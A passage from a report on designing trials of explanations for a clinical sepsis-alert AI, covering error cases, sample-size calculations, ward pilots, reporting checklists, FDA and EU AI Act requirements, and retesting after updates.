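Each clinician might judge 40 past patients, and the AI's advice would be wrong for ten of them. A specialist panel that knows how each patient fared should decide which advice is wrong, because the outcome alone does not show this. A risk estimate of 31% is not an error just because the patient turned out not to have sepsis, so the advice has to be something that can be right or wrong, such as "treat for sepsis now" or "sepsis unlikely".

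Where possible, the wrong advice should come from mistakes the model made on patients outside its training data, shown with the explanations it produced at the time. Errors that researchers invent may be too easy to spot, as the extreme drug doses in the simulated intensive care ward probably were. The set should include missed sepsis, false alarms, and a few data errors, such as a mistyped lactate, because explanations have the best chance of exposing data errors.

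The main result would be how often clinicians follow wrong advice, but the developer also needs to know how often they follow right advice, because an explanation that made them suspicious of all advice would lower both. The share of wrong advice in the experiment will differ from the share on a ward, where a sepsis alert may be wrong more often than it is right. The developer should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately and weight them by the alert's error rate on the ward.

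Averages can hide clinicians who do worse with the explanation, as in the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. To find them, the developer could have everyone in the three AI arms judge a first set of cases with the AI alone before using their assigned screen. The arm that stays with the AI alone would show how much clinicians' performance changes with practice.

Results for one person are imprecise, though. A clinician who follows 40% of wrong advice in the long run would follow between two and six of ten wrong recommendations in about 90% of tests. A shift from four to six is therefore weak evidence that the explanation made her more likely to follow wrong advice. The spread across all clinicians is more informative, especially if a few follow nearly all the wrong advice.

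### How many clinicians the comparison needs

Suppose that clinicians follow 40% of wrong advice from the AI alone, and the developer hopes that the explanation will cut this to 30%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each arm would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

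The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the fall.

But decisions by the same person are not independent. A trusting doctor will follow more of the wrong advice than a sceptical one, so ten decisions from one doctor provide less information than one decision from each of ten doctors. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect, where m is the number of relevant decisions per clinician and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same clinician:

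design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The developer then needs about 353 × 1.9 ≈ 671 decisions per arm. Of the 40 cases each clinician reviews, only the ten with wrong advice count, so each arm needs about 67 clinicians.

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that clinicians' underlying rates of following wrong advice have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The sample size depends heavily on the true correlation, which is hard to know in advance.

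| Wrong recommendations per clinician | Correlation | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 67 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 131 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 51 |

Doubling the number of wrong recommendations from 10 to 20 saves only 16 clinicians per arm, and it makes the session longer or the AI look worse. To detect a smaller benefit, such as a fall from 40% to 35%, the developer would need far more clinicians, about 279 per arm.

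Four arms of 67 clinicians require 268 in total. If each clinician reads 40 cases at two minutes per case, the trial would take about 360 clinician-hours in total. The developer should also decide beforehand which comparison matters most. If the explanation has to beat both the AI alone and the empty explanation, and each test uses a stricter 2.5% significance level to allow for two chances of a false positive, each arm needs about 81 clinicians.

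The calculation treats the ten errors as typical of all the model's errors. If everyone sees the same ten, the result may depend on one or two unusual patients. It would be better to collect several dozen real errors and give each clinician a random ten.

An explanation could still be harmful even if the test finds no significant difference. If two arms of 67 clinicians each had the same rate of wrong decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about 7 points lower with the explanation to 7 points higher. A developer who wants to rule out harm must decide how much would be acceptable and recruit enough clinicians to exclude anything worse.

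### On the ward, first silently

In a silent run, the system calculates scores and explanations for current patients but doesn't show them to staff. This puts no patient at risk from bad advice and takes little of clinicians' time. The run shows how accurate the alert is at this hospital and how often the chart is based on missing or outdated values.

It can also show that the decision from the first stage rarely arises. If doctors have usually started antibiotics before the alert would have gone off, an explanation meant to help them decide on antibiotics comes too late. The developer would have to make the alert go off earlier or give the explanation another purpose.

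A silent run can't show whether clinicians open explanations, so a pilot on one or two wards is needed next. The pilot should log each time a clinician opens an explanation and how they respond to the alert, since the overall rate of opening means little on its own. If clinicians open the explanation for fewer than, say, one in ten of the alerts they overrule, it isn't serving its purpose. The developer could then put the most important variable on the alert itself and repeat the pilot.

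The pilot can also include a small experiment in which the system offers the explanation for a random half of the alerts, so the hospital can compare what staff do with and without it under real working conditions. The log should run for several months, because people click on new features out of curiosity at first.

### What the reporting checklists ask for

Three guidelines cover how to report such a programme. DECIDE-AI is for early live tests like the pilot. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. These include the system's intended users, how it will fit into patients' care, and what staff currently do. SPIRIT-AI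 covers the plans for later trials and CONSORT-AI covers their reports, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains.

CLIX-M is about the explanation itself. Its 14 items start with the explanation's purpose and the three clinical ratings. Others cover how often explanations are correct, how certain and consistent they are, and whether they show causes. The rest deal mainly with bias, errors and limitations. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and plan to refine it with a wider group of experts.

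The CLIX-M checklist has no item that directly checks whether an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, since "correctness" means agreement with a known right answer. It also has no item that requires clinicians to interpret an explanation so that researchers can see whether they read it properly. A team can therefore do well on CLIX-M without discovering a misreading. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* reports a study of blood sugar predictions in which practising clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and concludes that this satisfied the requirement for clinical plausibility. This is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that a doctor would make better decisions with the explanations.

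The third document, the June 2025 framework by Lago and colleagues, proposes a card to accompany each explanation method. One part of the card describes the method, its intended audience and task, the cases in which it fails, and how the developer validated it. The other part reports results on the framework's four criteria, which include consistency and usefulness. The framework sets no pass marks, so a developer could fill in the card honestly and still release a method that explains poorly.

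Lago and colleagues would count an explanation as useful if it improved performance or made clinicians faster. But speed alone is a risky measure. The chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues suggests that an explanation can also make clinicians accept wrong advice faster.

### What regulators require

Neither the FDA's guidance on decision support nor the EU's AI Act explicitly demands proof that clinicians understand an explanation.

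The FDA updated that guidance in January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, gives detailed advice on how to let professionals review the basis of a recommendation. It recommends that developers describe the inputs, method and validation results in plain language, and tell users when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. Developers should also put the information that matters most for the decision first, to avoid overloading users. The guidance's only advice on testing is that developers may "in some cases" need to carry out usability tests.

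The FDA's fullest advice on making recommendations reviewable is for developers who want their software to stay exempt from device regulation. A sepsis alarm can't be exempt, so the advice applies to less urgent tools. The boundary is also unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer who replaced the alarm with a daily list of patients at risk might not know which rules applied.

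In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They encourage developers to communicate a device's purpose, performance, limits and, where possible, its logic, and to design this information around its users. The FDA comes closer to asking for proof in its 2016 general guidance on human factors, which recommends that device makers watch representative users carry out critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Reading an explanation would count as a critical task only if misreading it could cause such harm.

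In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. This requirement is stronger than anything in the FDA's decision support guidance, and providers would find it hard to show that they meet it without testing users. But neither article specifies a test or a pass mark.

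These duties will apply to most medical AI from 2 August 2028, after a 2026 amendment delayed them by a year. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, and the vast majority of devices with AI need this assessment.

Technical standards could turn the two articles into specific tests. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

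The duties might also change before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in September 2026 that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

### Testing after every update

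Developers update their software several times a year and can't recruit 268 clinicians each time, but most updates don't affect most of the evidence.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves scores unchanged | Check that a fixed set of past patients gets the same scores and charts |
| Model retrained on newer data with the same variables | Validation and faithfulness tests, and a comparison of old and new charts for the fixed set |
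| New labels, colours or layout | Think-aloud sessions |
| New input variables or a new explanation method | Faithfulness tests, think-aloud sessions and a controlled comparison |
| New users or a new decision | All five stages |

Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of the three levels supports this approach, since they consider tests without people most suitable once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. The expensive experiment with clinicians comes first, and automated tests then check whether anything its results depended on has changed. If the retrained model makes new kinds of errors, or its charts for the fixed set of patients look very different, the old results may no longer hold and the developer should test with clinicians again.

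Reusing materials also lowers the cost. The developer can reuse the cases from the controlled comparison with new participants, as long as it keeps those cases out of the training data and replaces the wrong advice with errors that the new version makes.

Written explanations from a language model are harder to manage because a new version may phrase every one differently. Clinicians then have no fixed layout to learn, and it is hard to tell whether earlier test results still apply. A hospital could keep using one version until the developer has tested the next, although this would delay improvements.

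The full programme may still be too expensive for a small company. The first three stages need about 30 clinicians even if the developer revises the explanation twice, and would probably have revealed the confusion among the oncologists in Madrid. A company that can't afford the comparison can also release the alert without an explanation and spend the money on validation, which it needs in any case.
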